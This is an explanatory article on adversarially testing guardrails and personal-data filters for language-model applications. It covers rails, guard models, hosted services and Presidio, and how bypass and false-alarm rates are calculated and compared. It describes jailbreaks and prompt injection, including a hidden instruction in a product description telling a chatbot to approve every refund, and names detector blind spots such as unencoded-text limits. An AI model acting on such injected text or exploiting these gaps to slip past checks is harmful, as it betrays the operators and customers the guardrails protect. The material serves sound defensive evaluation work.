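# How guardrail products and personal-data filters for language-model applications are adversarially tested

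## What guardrail products and personal-data filters do

In software built on a large language model, a guardrail is a program outside the model that inspects the text going in or coming out and can block or change it. Companies add guardrails because chatbots accept free text from strangers. Some try to make the chatbot write things its maker forbids or give away data, and many more type in more about themselves than the company wants to hold. Adversarial testing means attacking a guardrail and counting what gets through. The published counts differ a great deal, sometimes for the same product, partly because products differ in what they look for and where they sit in the application.

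### One request through an application

A customer might tell an online shop's support chatbot that the shop charged her twice for one order. She might give her name, phone number and, although nobody asked for it, her full card number.

A first filter reads the customer's message before the model does. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, filters at this point are called "input rails". According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, they can let the message pass, alter it or reject it. If they reject it, the model never receives the text. If they alter it, they might replace her card number with a placeholder and send the rest on. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes almost exactly her case: the service blocks the entire message, and she might see a warning against sharing financial details. She then has to write her complaint again, whereas a masking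 filter would have let it through without the number.

Next the application fetches the refund policy, her order record and perhaps an earlier email, and pastes them into the prompt, the full text the model receives. A retrieval filter reads these documents before they reach the prompt and can drop one, or cut or rewrite part of it. Someone other than the customer wrote them, perhaps a seller or somebody who once emailed the shop, so an application that checks only what the customer types can miss an attack hidden in them.

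Then the model writes its reply. If the shop lets the model use tools (other programs, such as the one that issues refunds), another filter can check which tool the model calls, what values it passes and what the tool returns. This could well be the most important check for a shop, since a wrong refund costs more than a badly worded reply.

An output filter reads the draft reply and, like an input filter, can pass, alter or reject it. It can catch faults that an input filter could not detect from the original message. For example, the search might also return the record of another customer with the same surname, and the model might copy that person's address into its reply.

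Guardrails can mask personal data in the model's input or output, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists both. Masking a card number in the input keeps it from the model and from the company running the model. If the number is masked only in the output, it stays off the screen, but the model has already read it.

### Attacks, thresholds and errors

A jailbreak is a request that the user writes to make the model break its provider's rules, such as a forbidden question that a customer disguises so that a chatbot will answer it. A prompt injection is text that makes the model follow instructions that neither its user nor its operator gave, and it often arrives inside a document or web page. For example, a seller might hide a line in a product description that tells the chatbot to approve every refund. A customer who then asks about the product has done nothing wrong.

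Vendors classify attacks differently. Microsoft sorts them by where the text comes from. "User prompt attacks" arrive in the user's own message and "document attacks" in third-party content. Google Cloud sorts them by what they do. Prompt injection uses crafted commands to make a model drop its usual instructions or reveal sensitive information, while jailbreaking gets past the safety rules built into the model. A command a customer types to extract private data is therefore a user prompt attack in Microsoft's scheme and a prompt injection in Google's. It helps to check which attacks each vendor counted before comparing their detection rates for "prompt injection".

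Many filters give each text a score and block whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are attacks (the numbers are invented). At a moderate threshold, the filter flags 25 messages, of which 16 are attacks. Its recall, the share of attacks that it caught, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, is 16 out of 25, or 64%, and the filter blocks nine harmless messages. If the shop raises the threshold and changes nothing else, the filter flags 12 messages, of which 11 are attacks. Precision rises to 92% and recall falls to 55%. The bypass rate, the share of harmful test items that a guardrail lets through under attack, also depends on the threshold.

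### Guard models

A guard model is a trained classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The models in the best-known family, Meta's Llama Guard, are themselves language models and write out their answers. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how an older version works. The software fills in a fixed template with a list of unsafe categories and the conversation so far, then asks the model to assess the last message from either the user or the chatbot. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line names the categories. The same model can therefore check both user messages and chatbot replies, and the developer can edit the category list.

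The standard list has 14 categories, coded S1 to S14, which range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse and are listed in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. They follow a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

A written verdict has no threshold, but a developer can add one. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the method for the third version. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by assigning probabilities to the candidates. The developer uses the probability of the verdict's first token as the score for "unsafe" and blocks content that scores above a chosen value. Two teams running the same Llama Guard can therefore honestly report different results if one uses the written verdict and the other uses a stricter cut-off.

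Llama Guard 4 reads both images and text. According to its model card on Hugging Face, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, it has 12 billion parameters, and Meta made it by cutting down a larger general model, Llama 4 Scout, and training it further as a guardrail. Other companies also host the model, which can make it unclear who developed it. NVIDIA's page, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, includes a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model.

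Llama Guard can miss attacks because its 14 categories cover harmful subjects, and an attack need not have a harmful subject. The line about approving refunds hidden in the product description, for example, may fit none of them. Meta publishes a second family of classifiers, Prompt Guard, for this gap. They are built to detect signs of an attempt to manipulate a model, whatever the subject. They are far smaller than Llama Guard (the second generation comes in sizes of 86 million and 22 million parameters) and return only a label with a score. The two families can correctly give the same text different labels. A blunt request for help with a violent crime is unsafe under Llama Guard's categories, but it contains no trick for Prompt Guard to detect. A test that counts such requests as Prompt Guard misses therefore measures it on a task it wasn't built for.

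### Guardrail frameworks

A guardrail framework decides which checks run, in what order, and what happens when one fires. The usual example is NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA publishes as open source. Its code repository listed 0.21.0 as the latest release in May 2026.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has five kinds of rail. Input, retrieval, execution and output rails do the checks described above in the customer example, with execution rails covering the tools. Dialogue rails steer the conversation. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, they work on a "canonical form" of each message, a short standard label for what the user wants. The customer's three sentences about a double charge might become something like "ask for a refund", and the developer's script then determines the next step, such as asking for the order number. Much of this has little to do with attackers. NVIDIA's examples of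 what rails are for include keeping a chatbot off politics and holding it to a particular style of language.

NeMo Guardrails relies on other components to judge whether text should be blocked. An input rail can call Llama Guard, run a personal-data filter, ask a general-purpose language model, or execute a few lines of custom code. With no rails enabled, the framework blocks nothing. A bypass rate reported for NeMo Guardrails therefore applies only to the configuration tested.

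Reports confuse the NeMo Guardrails framework with two other things. One is NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, a model NVIDIA publishes separately that classifies whether a text looks like a jailbreak. An input rail in NeMo Guardrails can call this model, and so can software that doesn't use the framework. NVIDIA's documentation also lists "jailbreak detection" as a common use of input rails, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether an author tested the model or the framework with some other detector.

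Language models are also trained to decline certain requests, so they often refuse even without a guardrail. Customers can't easily tell the two kinds of refusal apart, since a polite "I can't help with that" may come from a filter that blocked the message before it reached the model or from the model itself. If a tester sends 100 attacks through a complete application and gets 90 refusals, the filter may have stopped all 90 or none. To tell which refusals came from the filter, the tester needs the filter's own record. Some products provide one, such as Model Armor, which returns a description of which filters were triggered and which were not.

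### Hosted services

A hosted service runs on the vendor's computers. The application sends it a text and receives a verdict. The vendor keeps most of how the service works secret and can change it between tests, so a published result for a hosted service needs a date, much as a result for Llama Guard needs a version number.

Lakera, founded in 2021, sells the guardrail product Lakera Guard for use while an application is running and Lakera Red for assessing applications before launch, according to CRN's *Check Point To Buy AI Cybersecurity Startup Lakera*. Check Point (2025), a security company, announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to acquire Lakera, and CRN reported that the companies expected to close the deal in that year's fourth quarter.

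Prompt Shields is part of the guardrail controls in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. It scans for user prompt attacks only in the user's input, but scans for document attacks in both the user's input and the results that tools return. Scanning tool results makes sense because a web page fetched with a tool is also third-party text.

Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and replies for prompt injection and jailbreaks, as well as hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, sensitive data and malicious links. Google Cloud is unusually open about the detection threshold, which customers can set to one of three levels. "High" flags only near-certain violations, "Medium and above" flags more, and "Low and above" flags anything even slightly suspicious. Google Cloud calls "Low and above" potentially suitable for detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks,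 where a miss can be serious, but it also recommends starting that detector at "High" or "Medium and above" to limit false alarms. For its own Gemini Enterprise product, it advises "High". If a vendor tests at the most sensitive setting and a customer deploys at a recommended one, they will see different misses.

Model Armor's mode and the software that calls it also affect any test. In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor logs violations and lets the text through. In blocking mode, it only returns a verdict, and the calling software has to block the text, so even a correct verdict has no effect if the application ignores it. According to Google Cloud, the service evaluates each message without memory of the conversation and does not decode encoded text.

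Model Armor uses another Google service, Sensitive Data Protection, to handle personal data. The basic setup looks for six types, including card numbers, US social security numbers and Google's own access keys, but not customers' names or phone numbers. It can only report what it finds, and masking requires the advanced setup.

### Personal-data filters

A personal-data filter finds personally identifiable information (PII) and masks it. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio does this with two programs: an analyser that finds identifiers and an anonymiser that changes them.

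The analyser runs a set of recognisers, and Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes several kinds. The simplest is a pattern rule, which matches the shape of a string, such as four groups of digits. Some patterns come with a checksum. The last digit of a payment card number is set so that, when every second digit from the right is doubled and nine is subtracted from any result above nine, the digits add up to a multiple of ten. A mistyped card number usually fails this check. Names have no fixed shape, so Presidio finds them with a named-entity model, which has learned from examples to mark people, places and organisations in text. By default, the model comes from the software library spaCy. A context step then looks for related words near each match, such as "phone" beside a string of digits, and raises the match's score when it finds one. It compares only single words, so a two-word phrase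 does not count.

Each result has a type, a score, and the start and end of the matched text, called the span. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* includes a 2019 log for a test sentence containing a name, a card number and a phone number. The card number matched a pattern labelled "weak" and scored 0.3, which rose to 1.0 when the digits passed the checksum. The phone number's score started at 0.5 and rose by 0.35 because the word "phone" was nearby. The name's score stayed at 0.85. spaCy had marked the name and the opening digits of the card and phone numbers as entities, but only the name became a result by that route.

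A score of 0.85 for a name is a weight that somebody chose, not an 85% probability. Microsoft's *Recognizers Development* explains that each recogniser defines the confidence its own predictions receive. Microsoft's *Example 6*, for instance, gives a rule for US postcodes a score of 0.01 because it will match any five digits. With the word "zip" nearby, the default bonus of 0.35 would bring the score to 0.36, and a default minimum raises that to 0.4. The example then changes the bonus to 0.45, and the same sentence scores 0.46, although there is no new evidence that the digits are a postcode.

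The highest scores are no better founded. According to an answer in the project's GitHub discussion forum, a match that passes a checksum scores 1.0 regardless of the surrounding words, because very few false matches would pass. But one in ten random strings of digits passes the card checksum. If a shop uses sixteen-digit order numbers that begin with a 4, about a tenth of them will be flagged as card numbers with a score of 1.0. The same answer shows how to lower the maximum to 0.5 with one line of code, so the score is a setting rather than a probability. For names, spaCy's model doesn't supply a confidence score, so an ordinary full name and a doubtful nickname both get 0.85. Llama Guard's score does come from probabilities that the model computes for each text, but a tester would have to check whether nine in ten texts scored 0.9 are harmful.

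A single threshold for all of Presidio is therefore crude. At 0.6, with the scores in the 2019 log, Presidio reports every name that spaCy finds but misses a phone number with no helpful word beside it. A recall figure for Presidio means little without the threshold and the list of recognisers that produced it.

The anonymiser can then replace, mask, redact or encrypt each span. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* includes a reverse operation for encryption, so someone with the key can restore the text. By default, the anonymiser replaces each identifier with its type, so the customer's number becomes the label "PHONE_NUMBER" in angle brackets. When two recognisers match the same stretch of text, the anonymiser uses the result with the higher score, so the hand-set weights also determine which label appears in the masked text. If the scores are tied, it picks one arbitrarily, according to PyPI's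 *presidio anonymizer*.

PyPI's *Presidio Analyzer package* listed version 2.2.362 in May 2026, built from Microsoft's code repository. Rancher's *presidio-anonymizer python library* has since listed version 2.2.363 of the anonymiser. The project may have moved, because beam's catalogue entry, *data-privacy-stack/presidio*, places it under a different account name, but Microsoft's documentation still presents Presidio as a Microsoft project.

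Newer filters rely more on trained models. Presidio can now pass text to a language model and use the results. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering OpenAI's privacy-filter model in July 2026. AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026) describes it as a classifier that reads text in both directions and labels all of it in a single pass, marking items including names, addresses, emails and account numbers. This design removes the hand-written weights but leaves a tester less to inspect when something goes wrong.

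All these tools search for things that identify somebody directly, which is how Microsoft defines an entity in Presidio. A remark that the customer is the only dentist in her village could identify her, but it contains no such entity. The tools also miss some direct identifiers. In *Presidio*, Microsoft warns that the tool is not guaranteed to find everything and that users need other protections. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy whose teams have used Presidio alongside language models, also reports that it "isn't foolproof". Misses are hard to study because Presidio's decision log records why it marked a span but has no entry for spans it passed over. To count misses, a tester must already know where every identifier in the text is.

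## What a bypass rate and a false-alarm rate measure

Someone has to label the test texts before a tester can count the attacks a guardrail misses or the personal data a filter misses. For a guardrail, the tester then runs harmful and harmless texts through it and counts two kinds of error, the harmful texts it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. Testers use different denominators to turn these counts into rates, which causes much of the disagreement between published figures.

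### Bypass rates and their denominators

Suppose a tester sends a guard 200 unaltered harmful requests, and the guard flags 100 of them. The tester then applies an attack to all 200, and the guard flags only 20, all of which it had also flagged before the attack.

Before the attack, the guard caught 100 of the 200 requests. The attack gets 80 of those 100 past it, so the bypass rate is 80% of flagged items. The guard still misses the other 100, so 180 of the 200 pass, and the miss rate is 90% of all items. If the language model complies with half of the requests that reach it, 90 end in a harmful answer, and end-to-end success is 45% of all items. A paper could call any of these three rates its "attack success rate".

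The 80% figure, which divides by flagged items, is the right one for studying an attack because it excludes requests that would have passed anyway. A company choosing a guard needs the 90% figure, which divides by all requests, because dividing by flagged items can make a weak guard look better than it is. For example, if a guard flags only 10 of the 200 requests and misses 2 of those under attack, its bypass rate is 20% of flagged items. That looks far better than 80%, but the guard lets through 192 of the 200 requests.

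The bypass rate also depends on which requests the guard catches after alteration, because an alteration can make it flag something it had missed. If only 10 of the 20 requests it catches were among the 100 it originally flagged, the bypass rate would be 90% of those 100, and the miss rate would not change.

A tester who reports bypasses as a share of flagged items has to say what counted as flagged. If the guard gives scores, one tester might count every item above the blocking threshold, and another only the items the guard scored as near certain. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, October 2026) reports four bypass rates for one guard, from 70.9% to 100%, depending on the items, the flagging rule and the choice of attack.

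When testers try many attacks and report only the best one, its measured bypass rate is partly luck. If fifty attacks each had a true bypass rate of 50% and were tested on 100 items, the highest score would probably be about 61%. Reporting the best attack is fair because real attackers also pick their best, but testers should measure it again on fresh items.

### Repeated tries and small samples

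The rates so far assume one try per request. If an attack has a 5% chance of success per try and the tries are independent, the chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the attacker gets through at least once about 64% of the time. The same guard has a bypass rate of 5% with one try and about 64% with 20, so a bypass rate needs to come with the number of tries.

The 64% figure depends heavily on the tries being independent. Many guard models give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked request doesn't help. A 5% average could also mean that one request in twenty always gets through and the rest never do, in which case 20 tries at the same request would still succeed only 5% of the time. The real chance is probably between 5% and 64%, although an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 64%.

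Small tests add another uncertainty. A tester who finds 8 bypasses in 10 items and one who finds 80 in 100 both report 80%, but the first knows much less. A 95% confidence interval shows how much less. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With the Wilson method, a common choice for proportions, the intervals are:

| Result | Reported rate | 95% interval |
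|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The last line matters most to someone reading a vendor's page, because a guard that stops all 50 attacks in a test could still have a true bypass rate of 7%.

These intervals account only for chance in which items the tester sampled. They don't account for differences between those items and what attackers send, and they are too narrow if the items resemble each other. Ten requests, each reworded ten times, give 100 items but far less information than 100 separate requests.

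### False alarms when attacks are rare

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a guardrail blocks. It is calculated only from harmless items, so the number of attacks doesn't affect it as long as the harmless traffic stays the same. Precision, the share of blocked items that are attacks, does depend on the mix of attacks and harmless requests.

If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 attacks. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are real attacks, a precision of about 8%.

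The online shop's filter in the earlier example had almost the same false-alarm rate. At its moderate threshold, it blocked nine of 980 harmless messages, or 0.9%. But its precision was higher, at 64%, because one message in fifty was an attack, compared with one in a thousand here.

Better recall would barely improve precision, since a guard that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. This is why vendors compete over tenths of a percent, and why a false-alarm rate that looks small in a research paper can make a product unusable. How much false alerts matter depends on what an alert does. 999 of them do little harm if the guard only writes to a log that nobody reads, but if each one stops a customer from getting a refund, the shop may prefer to let some attacks through.

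### The trade-off in measured guards

A guard that blocks everything would score perfectly on a test containing only harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model asked to act as a moderator, missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones.

Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and gave the same items to six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards. The guard comparison leaves out one benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, because guards aren't meant to judge those. Averaged over the other six, the results were:

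| Model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a guard that Google built on its Gemma models, raise few false alarms but miss many harmful items. WildGuard misses fewer but raises more false alarms. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma differ by about six false alarms out of roughly 600 items, which could easily be chance, but the difference in their misses is far too large to be chance. This is partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm and the benchmarks contain others. WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage on the benchmark that shares its name, because the guard's training data overlapped with the benchmark.

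Some of the measured errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmarks. Hu had two other AI models relabel 150 items without access to the original labels. On the items from the Aegis benchmark, the two models' labels matched each other much more often than they matched the benchmark's. The wording of the task also affects general-purpose models' error rates. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%.

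To choose between such guards, a company has to decide how bad each error is. Hu gives a formula for the average cost per item:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of harmful items in the traffic, and λ is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. WildGuard's false-alarm rate is 8.3 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and its miss rate is 23.6 points lower. If one request in twenty is harmful, WildGuard is the better choice once a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If one in a thousand is harmful, a miss has to be about 350 times as bad. For a shop chatbot, that ratio seems too high for most misses, though perhaps not for a miss that lets it send money to a stranger.

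The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rates from the test would hold in the shop, and they probably wouldn't. Several of Hu's benchmarks include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, and false-alarm rates depend heavily on how many of those a tester includes. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, Llama Guard 3 about 5%, and one small guard from IBM's Granite family 72%.

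NotInject does something similar for prompt injection. The paper that introduced it, *InjecGuard* (2024), uses the term over-defence for blocking harmless text because it resembles an attack. The researchers looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in known injections than in ordinary user messages. They removed words that had made the list by accident and had language models write harmless prompts containing the rest, so every alert on NotInject is a false alarm.

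Lek and colleagues ran eight guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on NotInject and split the results by how many trigger words each prompt contained. Each group had 113 prompts.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
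| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite Guardian's rise from 2 prompts to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance, though WildGuard's rise from 1 to 3 could be. But none of the rates falls as more trigger words are added, which suggests that at least some guards react to individual words.

The zeros are less impressive than they look because these guards mostly check for harmful subjects. NotInject's prompts use the vocabulary of an injection but contain no harmful subjects, so the test is easier for these guards than for a detector built to find injections. ShieldGemma also missed a lot in Hu's test, so its zero may reflect that it rarely flags anything. Still, the numbers seem repeatable. Llama Guard 3's single false alarm in 339 prompts gives an accuracy of 99.7%, the same figure *InjecGuard*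 reports.

WildGuard's false-alarm rate is therefore about 1.5% on NotInject as a whole, 13% in Hu's mix and 23% on PHTest. Each rate is correct for its own test set, but a shop would see a different one.

Real harmless traffic can also contain text that triggers false alarms. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that guardrails commonly misclassified requests to review code, which a guardrail for a programming assistant would routinely receive. Output filters raised fewer false alarms in the same tests, which Unit 42 attributed largely to the models' own safety training.

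Dedicated guards seem to err towards misses rather than false alarms. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark covering many subject areas, reports that guardrails often show this bias. In Hu's results, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma show it too, while WildGuard and Aegis err slightly towards false alarms.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that the trade-off between bypasses and false alarms is unavoidable. They compared commercial services, open guards and general-purpose models on five collections meant to represent legitimate use and five of attacks. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services tested.

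Their results are F1 scores, so they don't translate directly into the rates above. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are. It can make a guard look better than it is when every item in a collection is an attack. No alert can then be wrong, so precision is 100%, and a guard that catches half the attacks scores 0.67.

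Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 1.000 on PHTest but 0.010 on one of the attack collections, so it missed nearly all of those attacks. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.922 on the same attacks but 0.112 on a public collection of prompts that people share for use with ChatGPT. If all of those prompts are harmless, it blocked about 94% of them. It scored at least 0.950 on two other collections of everyday requests, so an average would have hidden the low score.

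The title "no free lunch" overstates the results. Moving a single guard's threshold trades misses against false alarms, but one guard can still be better than another. Enkrypt AI's own service outscored one from a rival, Guardrails AI, on all ten collections and was also faster. Someone other than Enkrypt AI should repeat that comparison, but as reported it is a counterexample to the title.

Kumar and colleagues found that some general-purpose models detected attacks well when instructed to reason step by step, but took around eight seconds or more per request, while the fastest dedicated services took less than a tenth of a second. For this reason, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, argues in a project with NVIDIA that testers should measure misses, false alarms, delay and cost together.

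### Comparing guards at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose guard A catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate, and guard B catches 90% with a 1% rate. It isn't clear from these figures which guard is better, since A may catch more attacks only because its threshold is lower. The tester can raise A's threshold until its false-alarm rate is also 1%. If A then catches 85% of attacks, B is better for a company that can tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate. A might still be better at 5%, so the result applies only to the false-alarm rate at which the guards were compared.

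Goehausen and Sousa (2026) make matching central to their evaluation in *GATE AI*. They work for Constellation Network, which sells Gate AI, so they are testing their own company's product. The evaluation is useful here mainly because they explain their method, including several of its weaknesses.

Goehausen and Sousa scored Gate AI on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks, using one threshold for all of them. Many vendors choose a separate threshold for each benchmark, which makes every result look good, but customers can't do this because real traffic doesn't arrive sorted by benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa capped false alarms at 1%, which they say is roughly the level at which users start to ignore or work around a detector. Gate AI caught 95.4% of attacks at that threshold and 98.9% at a looser one, where the false-alarm rate was 4.2%.

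Gate AI's precision at the strict threshold was 99.6%, compared with 8% in the example of 100,000 requests, although the false-alarm rate is the same. Its precision was higher because about 73% of the test items were attacks, a share that can be calculated from one of the preprint's baselines. On the 100,000 requests, the strict threshold would give 95 real alerts and 999 false ones, a precision of about 9%. The looser threshold would catch three or four more attacks and add about 3,200 false alerts.

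To compare Gate AI with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa adjusted its threshold on each benchmark until its false-alarm rate matched the competitor's published rate. This reversed the result on ILION-Bench, which has many role-playing prompts. At its single threshold, Gate AI scored an F1 of 74.6%, below Lakera Guard's published 80.9%. When its threshold was adjusted to match Lakera Guard's false-alarm rate of 29.5%, Gate AI scored 83.9%.

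The comparison with Lakera covers seven benchmarks, but the two products' false-alarm rates are matched on only two, ILION-Bench and deepset. On deepset, a small public collection of prompt injections, Gate AI scored 88.7% and Lakera 82.3%, with false alarms at 0.7%. Lakera had no published false-alarm rate on three other benchmarks, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate AI's rate to 1% and compared it with Lakera at an unknown rate. The last two benchmarks contain only harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate is the result being compared.

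Even the two matched results favour Gate AI somewhat. Goehausen and Sousa picked the matching threshold on the same items they scored, which they acknowledge slightly overstates the result. They also trained Gate AI on part of each benchmark before testing it on the rest. When they held out each benchmark completely, Gate AI's overall F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6%, according to Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026). They took Lakera Guard's scores from earlier papers instead of running it themselves. For the other competitors, they show a matched result only where matching improves Gate AI's score, which removes much of the value of matching.

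The method is still the right one, but it needs a tester who has no competing product, runs every guard on the same items, and picks the thresholds on separate ones. The results would still only measure how the guards perform against fixed lists of attacks, some of which may have been in the guards' training data, and not against an attacker who adapts.

### The dispute over Lakera's false alarms

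Lakera says on a product page that its adaptive calibration "keeps false positives exceptionally low". According to Goehausen and Sousa, Lakera has advertised a rate as low as 0.1–0.2%. The rates in papers by other people are mostly much higher:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless traffic | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2% | Lakera's internal benchmark, with calibration for each customer | Lakera, according to Goehausen and Sousa |
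| 0.7% | Harmless prompts in deepset | Palit and colleagues, cited by Goehausen and Sousa |
| 12.4% | NotInject | *InjecGuard* |
| 17.4% | Harmless prompts from the WildGuard collection | *InjecGuard* |
| 29.5% | Harmless prompts in ILION-Bench | Chitan, who developed a competing system, cited by Goehausen and Sousa |

Constellation Network presents the false-alarm rates of 12.4% and 17.4% as the honest counterpart to Lakera's marketing. Researchers outside both companies measured them, but they can't disprove Lakera's lower figure of 0.1–0.2%. The 12.4% comes from NotInject, which consists entirely of prompts written to cause false alarms, and few customers receive traffic like that. The 17.4% is more worrying for Lakera, because Constellation Network describes the prompts behind it as a broader collection of legitimate ones. Both measurements date from 2024, while Goehausen and Sousa trace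 the 0.1–0.2% to a product announcement from autumn 2025. The hosted service changes over time, so the figures concern different versions of it.

Goehausen and Sousa, who compete with Lakera and so have an interest in how the low figure looks, trace it to the Challenging Moderation Benchmark. Lakera describes this benchmark as a multilingual set of edge cases that trip up moderation systems, and reports that its new moderation model produces 60% fewer false positives on it. That is a relative reduction, so customers can't work out from it how many harmless messages the model blocks. The figure also measures the detection of harmful content, whereas NotInject tests the detection of prompt injection, and the two figures may not describe the same detector. Outsiders can't rerun the benchmark because it is internal.

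Constellation Network's announcement and preprint give different false-alarm rates for Gate AI. The announcement, dated 26 May 2026, gives 2.06% on NotInject and 1.03% on the WildGuard prompts, and describes these as about 6 and 17 times lower than Lakera's. The accuracies in the preprint, dated a day later, imply rates of 2.7% and 1.4%, which reduce the ratios to about 5 and 12. Gate AI's rates are still lower than Lakera's, although it had trained on other prompts from both sets.

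A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block about 100 of the 99,900 harmless requests in the earlier example, and a rate of 12.4% would block about 12,400. The buyer's own rate could fall between these or outside them, and the only way to find out is to run the guard on many harmless messages from the buyer's own application. Even if the guard blocked none of 3,000 such messages, the 95% interval would extend to 0.13%, which is enough to support a claim that the rate is below 0.2% but not that it is below 0.1%.

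## Detection of known and unseen attacks

Most of the rates in the last section came from static test sets. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks, usually with harmless items mixed in, written in advance without regard to the guard being tested. Every guard gets the same items, so testers can compare different guards or versions of the same guard. The score is the share of items the guard gets right. It predicts performance on new attacks only if they resemble those on the list, and it doesn't measure how well the guard handles an attacker who changes the attack after each refusal.

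A published list also becomes less useful as a test over time. Guard makers may train on it, either deliberately or because other people have copied its items into larger collections. This is called contamination, and it can let a guard recognise those items without getting better at detecting other attacks.

### PINT and GuardBench

Lakera tries to prevent contamination by keeping the inputs of its Prompt Injection Test (PINT) private and promising never to train Lakera Guard "directly" on them. It publishes the test code and the scores. PINT has 3,007 English inputs. The attacks come from public datasets and Lakera's own database, which includes entries by players of Gandalf, its prompt injection game. The harmless inputs include real chat messages, public documents and "hard negatives", which share words or patterns with injections.

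That promise still allows Lakera to train Lakera Guard on other entries from the same database, which contain attacks by the same players in the same game. Competing products would not have had that training. Outsiders can't check the labels unless Lakera gives them access, which it offers to researchers.

A copy of the results on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, lists Lakera Guard at 98.1%, AWS's Bedrock Guardrails at 92.8%, an open detector from the security company Protect AI at 91.6% and Meta's Prompt Guard at 90.4%. The Lakera result is from June 2024 and the AWS result is from February 2025.

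GuardBench is a benchmark for guardrail models, built by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who don't sell a guardrail themselves. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and covers French, German, Italian and Spanish as well as English. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on its leaderboard. The best of them scored 86%, and the best model from NVIDIA or Meta scored 82%. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English, so the other four languages tested it on unfamiliar text. But 35 of the datasets existed before GuardBench, so a high score on those could mean that a model had already seen the test data in training.

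### Ten guards on new prompts

Testers can look for contamination by writing new attacks and seeing whether scores fall. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten open guard models 1,445 prompts each. Public collections supplied 1,300 of these: 700 jailbreaks, 100 plainly harmful requests and 500 harmless messages. Young wrote the other 145, of which 135 were meant to be refused. Many of them present a harmful request as office work or academic research.

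| Guard | Accuracy on new prompts | Accuracy on public prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51.0% | 60.9% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.7% | 56.2% | 6.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 46.9% | 84.8% | 37.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 41.5% | 87.1% | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 33.8% | 91.0% | 57.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.7% | 57.5% | 27.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 27.6% | 66.2% | 38.6 |
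| Llama Guard 3 8B | 24.8% | 51.1% | 26.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 24.1% | 64.8% | 40.6 |

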